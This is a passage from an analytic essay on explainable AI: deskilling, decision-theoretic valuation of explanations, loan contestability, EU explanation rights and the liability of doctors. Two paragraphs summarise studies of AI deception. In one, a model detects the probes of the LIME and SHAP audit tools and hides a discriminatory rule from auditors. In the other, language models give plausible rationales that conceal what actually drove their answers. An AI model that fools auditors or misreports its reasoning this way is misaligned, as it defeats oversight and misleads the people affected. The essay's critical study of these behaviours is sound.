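Skills can also decline if people stop practising them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors performed without AI after their clinics had introduced it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

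Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed 795 colonoscopies without AI before the centres adopted it and 648 without AI afterwards. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network reports the fall as six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

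This drop is worrying, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Trattner points out that other changes over the same period could have contributed. Scientific American reports that Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, wants further studies to confirm the effect. The study also tested AI use, not explanations, so it cannot show whether explaining the AI's output would have protected the doctors' skills.

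Randomised experiments avoid the problem of other changes over time, but they have covered much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI that gave answers on request. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used the AI did worse and gave up more readily. This experiment also tested AI help in general, and it measured performance immediately afterwards.

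Using AI does not always have this effect. Trattner describes a high-school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI lowered students' later unaided scores, while a tutor that guided them through the problems largely avoided the harm. He also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's decisions while they had it but led to no detectable loss or gain in skill.

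### Counting learning as a later payoff

A defender of the rational-agent standard can accept all of this and reply that learning is simply a payoff that arrives later. Guo and colleagues, in their work on explanations, say that their method can handle any use of an explanation in which there is a true state and the person is uncertain about it. A later case without the AI meets both conditions. For the two groups of doctors, the value of the explanation over both periods is

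$$\Delta_{\text{now}} + w\,\Delta_{\text{later}} = -2 + 5w$$

where $w$ is how much a right answer later counts compared with one today. The explanation is worth showing if $w$ is above 0.4.

As with today's decisions, the ideal agent's score on the later cases shows only how much room people have to improve. Researchers need an experiment on people to estimate the later term.

Blaettchen and Sinchaisri, in *Precise or Broad?*, model a similar trade-off over two periods, the first with advice and the second without. If the later task is almost the same, people can reuse the exact actions they were advised to take, so precise advice is better in both periods. If the later task is completely different, nothing carries over. Broad advice is better only between these extremes, and only if the designer gives enough weight to the later period.

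To apply this reply to a real system, researchers would have to estimate:

- how much the explanation changes unaided performance on the kinds of cases people will face later;
- how quickly that change fades;
- how many of those cases people will have to decide without the AI, or with an AI that is wrong;
- how much later decisions count compared with today's, and to whom.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can involve a worker more closely in a task that the AI does better than she does. Involving her lowers output now but builds the skill she needs when the AI fails. As the AI improves, involving her reduces output more and failures become rarer, so the firm has less to gain from her skill unless the remaining failures cause very large losses.

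Models like this cannot show how quickly real skills fade. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), for example, concludes that more AI assistance lowers long-run skill, but it assumes that AI replaces effort and that skill depends on effort. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, so it is not independent evidence for them.

People who agree on every estimate may still want different explanations if some care more about the future. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a manager who discounts future output at 33% a year and a worker who discounts it at 10%. Suppose the doctors' 100 unaided cases come three years after the first 100. At those rates, a right answer on the later cases is worth about 0.37 of a right answer today to the manager and 0.74 to the worker. The explanation's value is −2 + 5 × 0.37, or about −0.1, for the manager, who would leave it out, and −2 + 5 × 0.74,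 or about 1.7, for the worker, who would want it. Both calculations assume that the doctors still remember the lesson after three years, but the experiments by Gajos and Mamykina and by Buçinca and colleagues tested people in the same session.

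## Explanations for contesting decisions and holding people to account

In the studies so far, the person who sees the explanation is also the one who decides. A rejected loan applicant may want an explanation too, and so may a regulator who reviews the bank's decisions. Suppose a bank decides 1,000 applications and gets 900 right, whether or not its staff see explanations. If it also explains its decisions to applicants, and 30 who were wrongly rejected use the explanations to get their loans, the bank ends up with 930 right. A study that measured only the initial decisions would find that the explanations had no effect.

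The proof that an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation assumes that the agent already has the case data and knows how the software works. These applicants usually have neither the data nor that knowledge, so the proof doesn't apply to them, and even a perfectly rational applicant could learn something from an explanation.

### Changing the applicant or changing the decision

Computer scientists have mostly studied how explanations can help with recourse, by telling people what to change to get a better decision next time. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) contrast recourse with contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan. She might pay off an old debt so that she can afford the new loan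 and the bank approves it. If she contests the decision instead, she claims that she would have repaid the loan even without that change.

Seeking recourse and contesting a decision require different information. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse depends on things a person can change, such as her savings, while a complaint about discrimination usually concerns things she can't easily change, such as race or age. They also describe recourse as cooperative and contestability as adversarial, since a company may not want people to find its mistakes. A bank could therefore give all its applicants excellent advice about recourse without revealing anything that would help them challenge its decisions.

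### Wrong about the person or wrong given the evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Write $y = 1$ if an applicant would repay and $y = 0$ if she would not. A decision that doesn't match $y$ is wrong about the applicant, and they call such a decision "normatively contestable".

The bank cannot see the future, so it looks at features $x$, such as income and debts, and accepts some risk of error. It lends if the probability of repayment is above a threshold $\tau$. The correct decision given the evidence is

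$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(y=1 \mid x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bank's actual decision can differ from this because it uses a model's estimate $\hat{p}$ instead of the true probability, and the recorded features $\tilde{x}$ instead of the true ones:

$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

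If $\hat{d}(\tilde{x})$ differs from $d(x)$, the decision is wrong given the evidence, or "epistemically contestable".

Take an applicant called Ana. The bank's threshold is 80%, and its model puts her chance of repaying at 70%, so the bank rejects her. There are four possibilities:

| True chance of repayment, given her features | Would Ana have repaid? | Wrong about Ana? | Wrong given the evidence? |
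|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | No | No |
| 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90% | No | No | Yes |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is common. If the model is right about people like Ana, seven in ten of them would repay, but the bank rejects them all because it considers the risk too high.

The distinction resembles the one between outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Outcomes are a poor guide to whether someone decided well, but they matter greatly to the person affected. An examiner should withdraw an accusation against a student who did not cheat, however damning the evidence looked, but doing so doesn't imply that the examiner was careless. Correcting a decision therefore requires a different standard from blaming the person who made it.

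In this framework, "correct" always means correct by the decision-maker's own aims, so Ana cannot use it to argue that an 80% threshold is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this restriction because most disputes never reach a court and the two sides have to negotiate. A bank committed to its own rules should give way when an applicant shows that it has broken them.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

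Many explanation tools test how a model's output changes when its input changes. A loan applicant can compare the result with her own sense of how lending should work, and some legal scholars have suggested that a conflict between the two gives her grounds to challenge the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three such tools and find that even if her intuition is correct, a conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case.

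A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose Ana earns €2,990 a month and learns that the bank would have approved her at €3,000. If Ana and an otherwise identical applicant earning €3,000 deserve the same decision, the bank must be wrong about at least one of them. But its mistake could be approving the other applicant rather than rejecting Ana. Different decisions for similar applicants can also be justified, as when one is 17 and the other is 18 and legally able to sign the contract.

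LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a case and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Suppose the formula shows that asking for a larger loan would raise Ana's estimated chance of repaying, which seems backwards. The model might estimate 60% for a loan of €10,000 and 62% for €11,000, when the true figures are 60% and 58%. The backwards result reveals that the estimate for the larger loan is wrong, but the bank is still right to reject both applications because her true chance of repaying is below the 80% threshold either way.

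Even that conclusion requires the formula to fit the model well. The average squared gap between the two must be smaller than the variation the formula attributes to loan size. Otherwise the odd result may come from the formula rather than the model.

An Anchor is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer in similar cases. Suppose the model rejects 95% of nearby cases with a recent job change, while Ana believes that a salary like hers is always enough for a loan. If she is right, and more than 5% of all nearby cases have both the salary and the job change, the model must be rejecting some people it should approve. But if Ana could prove that her salary settles her own case, she could show that the bank was wrong without the Anchor. Rules like Ana's also usually have exceptions, since large debts can outweigh a high salary.

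Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so finding one near Ana's case is weak evidence that the bank made a mistake about her. It may still be a good reason to look more closely.

### Evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so the same procedure can produce many models that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person.

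Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, of which 70 reject Ana and 30 approve her. If rejection is correct given her features, 30 models are wrong. If approval is correct, 70 are wrong. At least 30% are therefore wrong about her in either case:

$$P(\text{wrong given the evidence}) \ge \min(\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that reject})$$

The bank happened to use one of these models, so there was at least a 30% chance that it would use one that was wrong about Ana. This assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose.

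We cannot tell from the result which decision is correct, and most of the models agree with the bank. If all 100 rejected Ana, the formula would give a minimum of zero, although they might all have learned the same mistake from the same data. Disagreement between models therefore seems a better reason to review her case than to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote explicitly distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and require only the first for contestability.

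Wrong data are a more straightforward ground for contesting a decision. A bank might have an old employment status, count the same debt twice or mix up two people with the same name. Ana can show that the error matters if the bank lets her rerun its model with the correct data. If the model now approves her, the bank can defend the rejection only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that people be able to see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

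The remaining kind of evidence is a relevant fact missing from the model's inputs. Suppose applicants with Ana's features repay 70% of the time, but those who also have a signed contract for a permanent job repay 92% of the time. The rejection was correct given the features the bank used, but the bank should approve her once it sees the contract. Similarly, a student accused of cheating could produce early drafts of her essay.

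To support this, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who considers additional facts makes no more wrong decisions on average. But real decision-makers can use extra information badly, as the radiologists did with the AI's output. A bank also rarely has data on how often people with a particular kind of contract repay, so it has to judge the new evidence without the model. And applicants will submit only the facts that help them, which a careful reviewer would have to allow for.

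Sometimes no such evidence exists. An applicant who looks unlikely to repay might win the lottery next year, but she can't prove that today.

### When a counterfactual does support a challenge

Counterfactuals are most useful in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly set aside. Huang and Grote give the example "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". This shows that the employer's model used something it should not have, though not that the applicant would have been good at the job. It can be grounds for a challenge even if the decision was accurate.

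Other cases need more evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and was rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. It would help him to know that a better score would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his condition caused the low score and had little to do with how well he could do the job. He had reports from earlier jobs that supported this, but another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might not have such evidence.

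One decision usually has many true counterfactuals, and an employer can choose which to reveal. It might truthfully tell an applicant that another year of experience would have got him the job, but hide what he most needs to know, which is that being white would have done so too. Huang and Grote, following earlier work, call this "explanation hacking".

Checking race and sex separately would not be enough either. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

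Huang and Grote also imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a model predicts to be at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, he would not be at high risk if he ate meat, presumably because vegans are more likely to lack iron. Yaojun argues that this pattern doesn't apply to him because he has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron in the body. The example is slightly flawed, because thalassaemia can itself cause fatigue. The model may therefore have made the right prediction for the wrong reason, a problem Freiesleben and colleagues warn about.

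Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system, so that they can find the counterfactuals they need. Behm could ask about both his test score and his race. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Huang and Grote think counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for dealing with errors in the data, and that a bank should show applicants their records instead.

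The discussion so far has covered one person contesting one decision. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) take a wider view in *Two Means to an End Goal*. They interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI, who sorted cards describing ways to explain and contest decisions. The experts also discussed an algorithm that a French welfare agency uses to detect fraud, from the perspectives of the agency and of a fictional claimant the algorithm had flagged.

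The study distinguishes challenges in court from those made through other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones. Collective challenges matter because a claimant who sees only her own file cannot tell whether the algorithm flags, for example, single parents more often than others. The experts also stressed that explanations and appeals achieve little if the policy behind a system conflicts with values such as fairness. Ana's bank could correct everything it counts as an error and still have an unfair lending policy. The researchers recruited this small group of experts partly through their own networks, so the experts' views are more useful for identifying problems than for showing how common those problems are.

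Experiments are needed to test whether people who receive better evidence get more wrong decisions reversed, because neither the proofs nor the interviews can establish this.

### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws give people rights to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk.

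| Provision | Decisions it covers | What a person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22 | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Decisions based solely on automated processing, where the law allows them by contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to give her point of view, and a way to contest the decision |
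| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant effects | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

The word "solely" could have made Article 22 easy to avoid, since a company could add a person who approves whatever the software recommends. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted "decision" broadly, ruling that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

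The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations of automated decisions in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost only €10 a month, according to cdbf.ch's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The Court says in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge the automated decision".

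The firm does not have to hand over its algorithm, but it must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

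That suggestion comes close to accepting a counterfactual explanation. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, such an explanation may help a person understand a decision without giving her enough grounds to overturn it. They say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three of their stronger kinds of evidence. The case for seeing and correcting one's data is strong, and the right to express a point of view fits well with submitting new facts. Their claim that people should also learn how often equally good models disagree goes further than the Court's ruling.

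Article 86 of the AI Act is especially relevant to AI advice because it also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI's output. Huang and Grote's account assumes full automation, and they acknowledge that human involvement makes a decision harder to contest. A loan officer may misuse a good recommendation or correct a bad one, so the applicant needs to know what the officer did with it. Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI's role, but only where EU law does not already provide this right (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that this condition may limit Article 86's practical effect.

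The right also covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes many systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. AI that reads medical scans usually counts as high-risk under the Act's separate rules on regulated products, so the patient in the biopsy example would probably have to rely on other laws.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted that summer, postponed many rules for high-risk AI but not Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems and the duties of the companies that make or use them. These postponed rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December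 2027.

A person can already invoke Article 86, but the rules that determine whether a system is high-risk do not yet apply to the systems it covers. A company could argue that it owes no explanation until those rules apply. The amended Act also applies to high-risk systems already in use before the rules start only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, this could exempt a bank that keeps using an old system. Courts will have to decide whether that reading is right.

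### Why a reviewer needs the real reasons

A person who is entitled to an explanation needs it to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what led the AI to its output. Someone who only wants to make one accurate decision may not need a faithful explanation. In the hotel-review experiment, even a random heat map improved people's accuracy, probably because it made them more willing to follow an AI that was usually right.

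Reviewing decisions is a different task from making them. Suppose two banks use AI systems that reject the same 100 applicants, 90 of whom would have defaulted. The first bank's system uses applicants' debts and the second's uses their neighbourhoods, but both display the reason "debts too high". Loan officers who follow the advice do equally well at both banks. But the second bank's explanations would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether it uses neighbourhoods improperly, and comparing these 100 decisions with their outcomes would not reveal the problem.

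The false reason also hides how the system might behave later. If a neighbourhood becomes richer, the second bank may keep rejecting people there who could now repay. A regulator who knew the real reason could predict this.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a company could deliberately produce such false explanations. Both tools test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike any real person. The researchers built a system that detected these cases and applied a harmless rule to them, while using a discriminatory rule for real people. In one demonstration, the system predicted re-arrest from race but the explanations attributed its predictions to unrelated features, so an auditor who had only the explanations would have approved it.

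Written rationales can mislead without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. The rates are weak evidence about current models, but the experiment shows why a reviewer should test a rationale before treating it as a record of how the AI reached its answer, for instance by changing the supposed reason and checking whether the answer changes.

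When a person makes the final decision, a reviewer needs more than a faithful account of the AI. Suppose a doctor overrules an AI and the patient later becomes seriously ill. To judge the doctor fairly, the hospital needs to know what the AI recommended, what explanation she saw, what else she knew about the patient and why she disagreed. It is best to record this at the time, because people who know the outcome may misremember how obvious it was. Schmude and colleagues cite European Commission guidelines that similarly recommend that organisations record the data and processes behind a system's outputs.

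### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

If the patient sues, a court will usually ask whether the doctor met the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. The details vary between countries, but a bad result does not by itself prove negligence. For example, a doctor who orders a biopsy for a flagged patient is not negligent just because the patient turns out to be healthy.

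This standard is closer to strategy-graded reliance than to outcome-graded reliance, since it depends on the doctor's conduct and on what they could have known. But the comparison is with a competent colleague who has limited time and ordinary knowledge, not an ideal agent, so a doctor could meet the standard and still be far below the rational-agent benchmark. The standard may also change as AI becomes more common, because ignoring a tool that most doctors use may start to look careless.

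Outcomes still affect who can bring a claim, because a patient normally has to show that the doctor's negligence caused harm. Suppose a doctor in the original biopsy example ignores all 180 of the AI's flags. She treats every flagged patient the same way, but only the 90 who have the disease could be harmed by a missed diagnosis. The other 90 avoid an unnecessary biopsy, so they have no grounds to sue.

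Experiments suggest that AI advice affects how people judge doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as potential jurors. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of either standard care or an unusual treatment. In every version, the doctor's decision harmed the patient.

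When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more leniently than doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, participants did not show the same leniency toward doctors who rejected it and gave standard care. Some legal scholars had expected jurors to punish doctors for following unusual AI advice, so this result was reassuring for makers of such systems, but less so for doctors who have good reason to overrule the AI.

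In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a problem on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found the problem than if the AI had missed it too.

This makes some sense, because a flag is evidence that the radiologist should have considered. How much it should count against her depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. If most of its flags are false, a competent radiologist will reasonably dismiss many of them, and some of the dismissed flags will turn out to be correct. A juror sees only the case in which she was wrong, so a fair trial would need the AI's error rates as well as its answer in that case.

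The patient always came to harm in both experiments, so the experiments cannot show how much the outcome influenced participants. The bypass experiments described earlier did find that outcomes influence people's judgments of doctors. Participants also read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other.

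If doctors expect more blame for overruling an AI, they may follow it even when they believe it is wrong. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, and she thinks her own answer is right with probability $q$. An error costs her 1 if she followed the AI and $1 + L$ if she overruled it, where $L$ is the extra blame. Overruling is better for her when

$$(1-q)(1+L) < q, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{1+L}{2+L}$$

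If she faces no extra blame for overruling the AI, she should do so whenever she is more than 50% sure it is wrong. If an error is twice as bad for her when she has overruled the AI ($L = 1$), she needs to be more than 67% sure. A doctor who is 60% sure would then follow the AI, although overruling it would be better for the patient. Researchers who measured only her decisions might conclude that she trusted the AI too much, when in fact she was protecting herself from a lawsuit.

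### Appeals that change nothing

A right to human review is worth little if the reviewer repeats the first decision. Suppose Ana appeals and a bank employee looks at the same data, AI score and explanation. In the wild-bee experiment, seeing similar photographs as explanations made people more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. A reviewer could be persuaded in the same way, though that study did not involve appeals. The bank could then say that a person had checked its decision and that Ana had received an explanation, even though neither the review nor the explanation had made an error more likely to be found.

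Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the right to contest. They accept that their alternatives would be expensive. A bank would have to train several models, let applicants query them and read any new evidence people submit. Huang and Grote add that applicants who learn how a system works can also learn to manipulate it, and that already privileged people are likely to be better at this. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an institution cannot support a meaningful challenge to a decision, it may be questionable whether the institution should automate that decision at all.

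An institution could test whether its appeals process works by giving reviewers some decisions it already knows are wrong and counting how many they reverse. It would also need to include correct decisions, because a reviewer who reversed everything would catch every error. And it should record how many wrongly rejected people appeal. If only 20 of 100 appeal and reviewers reverse half of those decisions, 90 people are left with the wrong decision, even if the explanations looked good to the people who wrote them.

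## Can every purpose of an explanation be written as a decision problem?

A defender of the rational-agent standard can treat an appeal, an audit or a later case decided without the AI as another decision that an explanation might improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's method requires a true state that someone is uncertain about, and all three decisions involve one.

Two of their examples involve people who build or inspect AI systems. In one, a developer uses explanations to repair a faulty model. The state is the set of correct answers to some test cases, her action is the repaired model, and the payoff is that model's accuracy on the cases. In the other, a researcher wants to know which fault in the training data made a language model flatter its users, and she scores a point if she names the right one.

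In an earlier version of their paper, they accept that the method fits some decisions badly, such as choosing a start-up, because past data may not predict its success. They suggest that explanations could play very different roles in such cases. The view that every purpose of an explanation reduces to a decision problem is therefore stronger than theirs, but it is useful to test.

### One refused loan

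Ana, the loan applicant from the previous section, has to choose between appealing the bank's refusal and accepting it. The state is whether the refusal contains an error that the bank's reviewers would correct. Suppose the loan is worth €1,000 to her and an appeal costs her €200 in time and paperwork. She gains €800 if she appeals and wins, loses €200 if she appeals and fails, and gets nothing if she accepts the refusal. She should appeal if her chance of winning is above 20%.

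Of every 1,000 refused applicants, 100 have such an error. With no other information, Ana's chance is 10%, so she should not appeal. Now suppose the bank explains each refusal by listing the entries in the applicant's file that counted most against her, and some applicants see an entry they don't recognise:

| | Error | No error | Total | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees an unfamiliar entry | 80 | 90 | 170 | 47% |
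| Sees nothing unfamiliar | 20 | 810 | 830 | about 2.4% |
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The 170 applicants who see something unfamiliar should appeal. The explanation's average value to a refused applicant is

$$\frac{80 \times 800 - 90 \times 200}{1000} = €46$$

A letter saying only that Ana "did not meet our criteria" would leave her chance at 10%, so it would be worth nothing in this calculation. Even the clearest explanation would be worth nothing if the reviewers never changed a decision.

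The calculation also lets us compare explanations with other reforms. If the bank explained nothing but cut the cost of appealing to €50, every refused applicant should appeal, and the average gain would be €50. With both reforms, it would be €71.50. A consumer group that could win only one of them might therefore ask for cheaper appeals. It could not have learned to prefer that reform by measuring the accuracy of the bank's first decisions.

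### Whose payoffs count

Cheaper appeals would give the bank 1,000 cases to review instead of 170. The calculation so far has ignored the bank's own costs and gains. Suppose each review costs it €150 and each corrected refusal earns it €250. For every 1,000 refusals, explaining its decisions then costs the bank €5,500 and gains the applicants €46,000. The method can produce both figures, but it does not determine how to weigh them against each other.

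Jessica Hullman's advice to compare several payoff functions works well here. Anyone who thinks a euro gained by an applicant matters at least as much as 12 cents lost by the bank should favour explaining.

But if a review costs €500, the bank loses €65,000, and an analyst who counts every euro equally finds a net loss of €19,000. People who give applicants more weight will disagree with her, and others will deny that the total should decide the matter.

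### A right to know why

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they cannot realistically avoid. The right protects what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. She opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest and execute Josef K. without telling him the charge. Because he didn't know what rule he was accused of breaking, he could not have obeyed it or shown that he hadn't broken it.

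She distinguishes two kinds of explanation that people need. A causal explanation describes what people generally have to do to get a result, such as keeping their debts low. A normative explanation states the rule and the reasons for it. Suppose an employer tells a job applicant that it rejected her because of her credit score. The applicant now has some evidence of unfairness, but she may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful. Without the employer's reason, she can't easily see what to challenge.

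This argument still treats explanations as a means to an end, since people need them to defend their interests. Vredenburgh also agrees that costs count, but she compares them differently from the analyst who adds up euros. A right must be justifiable to each person, so a net loss of €19,000 would not settle the question. One would have to ask whether the bank's objection to its burden is stronger than refused applicants' objection to a system whose mistakes they cannot correct. To keep the burden tolerable, she asks institutions to provide only a general account of their rules and free experts to help people use it, as caseworkers do in welfare systems.

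An analyst can include such a right as a constraint and look for the cheapest arrangement that gives every refused applicant an explanation. The calculation would then help the bank decide how to explain its refusals, but not whether it must explain them.

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that they don't in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, instead treat explaining AI systems as a moral duty that goes beyond the language of rights.

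### When the rule itself is in dispute

Suppose the bank followed its own rules correctly. Under those rules, it counts seasonal income at half its value, and Ana, who picks fruit in summer, thinks this is unfair. It is now harder to say what the true state is.

Sometimes a dispute about a rule is a dispute about facts. Vredenburgh describes an Australian government algorithm for finding people who had been overpaid welfare. It treated yearly income as if it had been earned evenly through the year, so many people with seasonal jobs got mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing the details of how the algorithm had handled their own case, because there are records of what someone earned in a given fortnight. If Ana's bank says that seasonal workers default more often, researchers can check that too.

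But suppose they do default more often, and Ana still thinks the bank should not hold it against her. An analyst could define the state as whether a regulator would strike the rule down. This gives Ana a well-defined choice about whether to complain, but it leaves out whether the rule is fair. An explanation that convinced people they could not defeat an unfair rule would score well, because it would spare them hopeless complaints. If the analyst instead defined the state as whether the rule is fair, two analysts with different views of fairness would classify the same case differently, and they could not use repayment data to settle which of them was right.

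Hullman's view that nobody should evaluate decisions without a true state seems too strong here. Ana can give reasons against the rule, the bank can give reasons for it, and other people can judge whose reasons are better, even with no recorded outcome to score against.

Explanations can also help people work out what they want. When American agencies propose a new rule, they explain their reasons and invite comments. Vredenburgh points out that someone asked, without an explanation, whether internet providers should treat all data equally might have no idea what to consider. A decision problem takes payoffs as given, but these explanations help people decide what their payoffs are.

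### Reasons that change nothing

Now suppose that the bank's refusal was correct and fair, and that Ana knows an appeal would fail. In the framework by Guo, Ustun and Hullman, a payoff $u(a, s)$ depends only on the action and the state, so a signal has value only if it can change what someone does. Ana should accept the refusal whatever the explanation contains, which makes its value to her zero:

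$$R_Z - R_\varnothing = 0$$

A defender could reply that Ana has other decisions to make, such as whether to try another bank or pay off a debt first. This is a good reply for most applicants. But suppose Ana is about to emigrate and will never borrow in this country again. Does the bank still owe her its reasons?

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, argues that explanations are valuable in themselves as well as for their results, because systems that nobody can explain may be dehumanising. He offers three separate arguments, based on participation, knowledge and actualisation. Giving someone reasons may be part of treating her humanely, as listening is part of a conversation, which would answer the objection that explanations are just a means to humane treatment.

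Vredenburgh's argument gives Ana less support in this case, because it rests on what people can do with an explanation. Vredenburgh writes that explanations and appeals depend on each other. Someone whose benefits an agency has stopped cannot use an explanation to overturn the decision without an appeals process, and an appeals process does little for people who do not know whether to appeal.

To include the value of simply knowing the reasons, an analyst has to model the bank's choice instead of Ana's. The bank can explain or stay silent, and its payoff includes an amount $v$ for each person it gives reasons to. If an explanation costs €3 and changes nothing else, the bank should explain when $v$ is above €3. Decision theory can therefore represent intrinsic value, but the analyst has to supply $v$, whereas the €46 in the appeal example was unknown until it was calculated.

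Writing down $v$ can still be useful. In the comments under Hullman's October 2025 blog post on critiques of decision theory, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggests also using decision analysis in reverse. If the analysis recommends something that seems wrong, the analyst looks for the faulty assumption. A bank that won't spend €3 on explaining a refusal is in effect valuing the applicant's understanding at less than €3, and its critics can ask it to defend that figure.

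If the bank does owe Ana reasons, an explanation tool's output may not be enough. SHAP might show how much her income lowered the model's estimate. Graff argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that such tools do not show a model's reasons for its output. The bank would also have to tell her why it counts seasonal income at half its value, and that reason comes from the people who set its lending policy.

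### Matching the explanation to its purpose

One can also judge explanations by their purposes without converting those purposes into payoffs. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) identifies four questions for anyone who designs an explanation: what to explain, to whom, why and how. The answers to the first three determine which ways of explaining are suitable.

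His account concerns aims such as having true beliefs or understanding something. He gives the example of Anne, who thinks a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low, but her application listed her salary with two digits swapped. If Anne wants true beliefs, she should use whatever means would correct this one, such as seeing the data in her file. A developer who wants to know how the model behaves across many cases would learn little from Anne's file and needs a different explanation.

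On this account, Anne's explanation can succeed even if she never acts on it. The account therefore covers purposes that the appeal calculation leaves out, and it explains why no single method is best for everyone. But Buchholz's rule only identifies which means suit an aim someone already has, so it cannot settle whether a bank must serve Anne's aims as well as its own. Read literally, his principle also recommends any explanation that furthers the aim, however small the benefit and however great the drawbacks.

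A decision problem accounts for costs better than Buchholz's questions do, so the two approaches can work together. A bank could use the questions to list the people who need an explanation and what each needs it for. It could then calculate payoffs for the purposes that have an agreed true state, and judge the others another way.

### When the measure takes over

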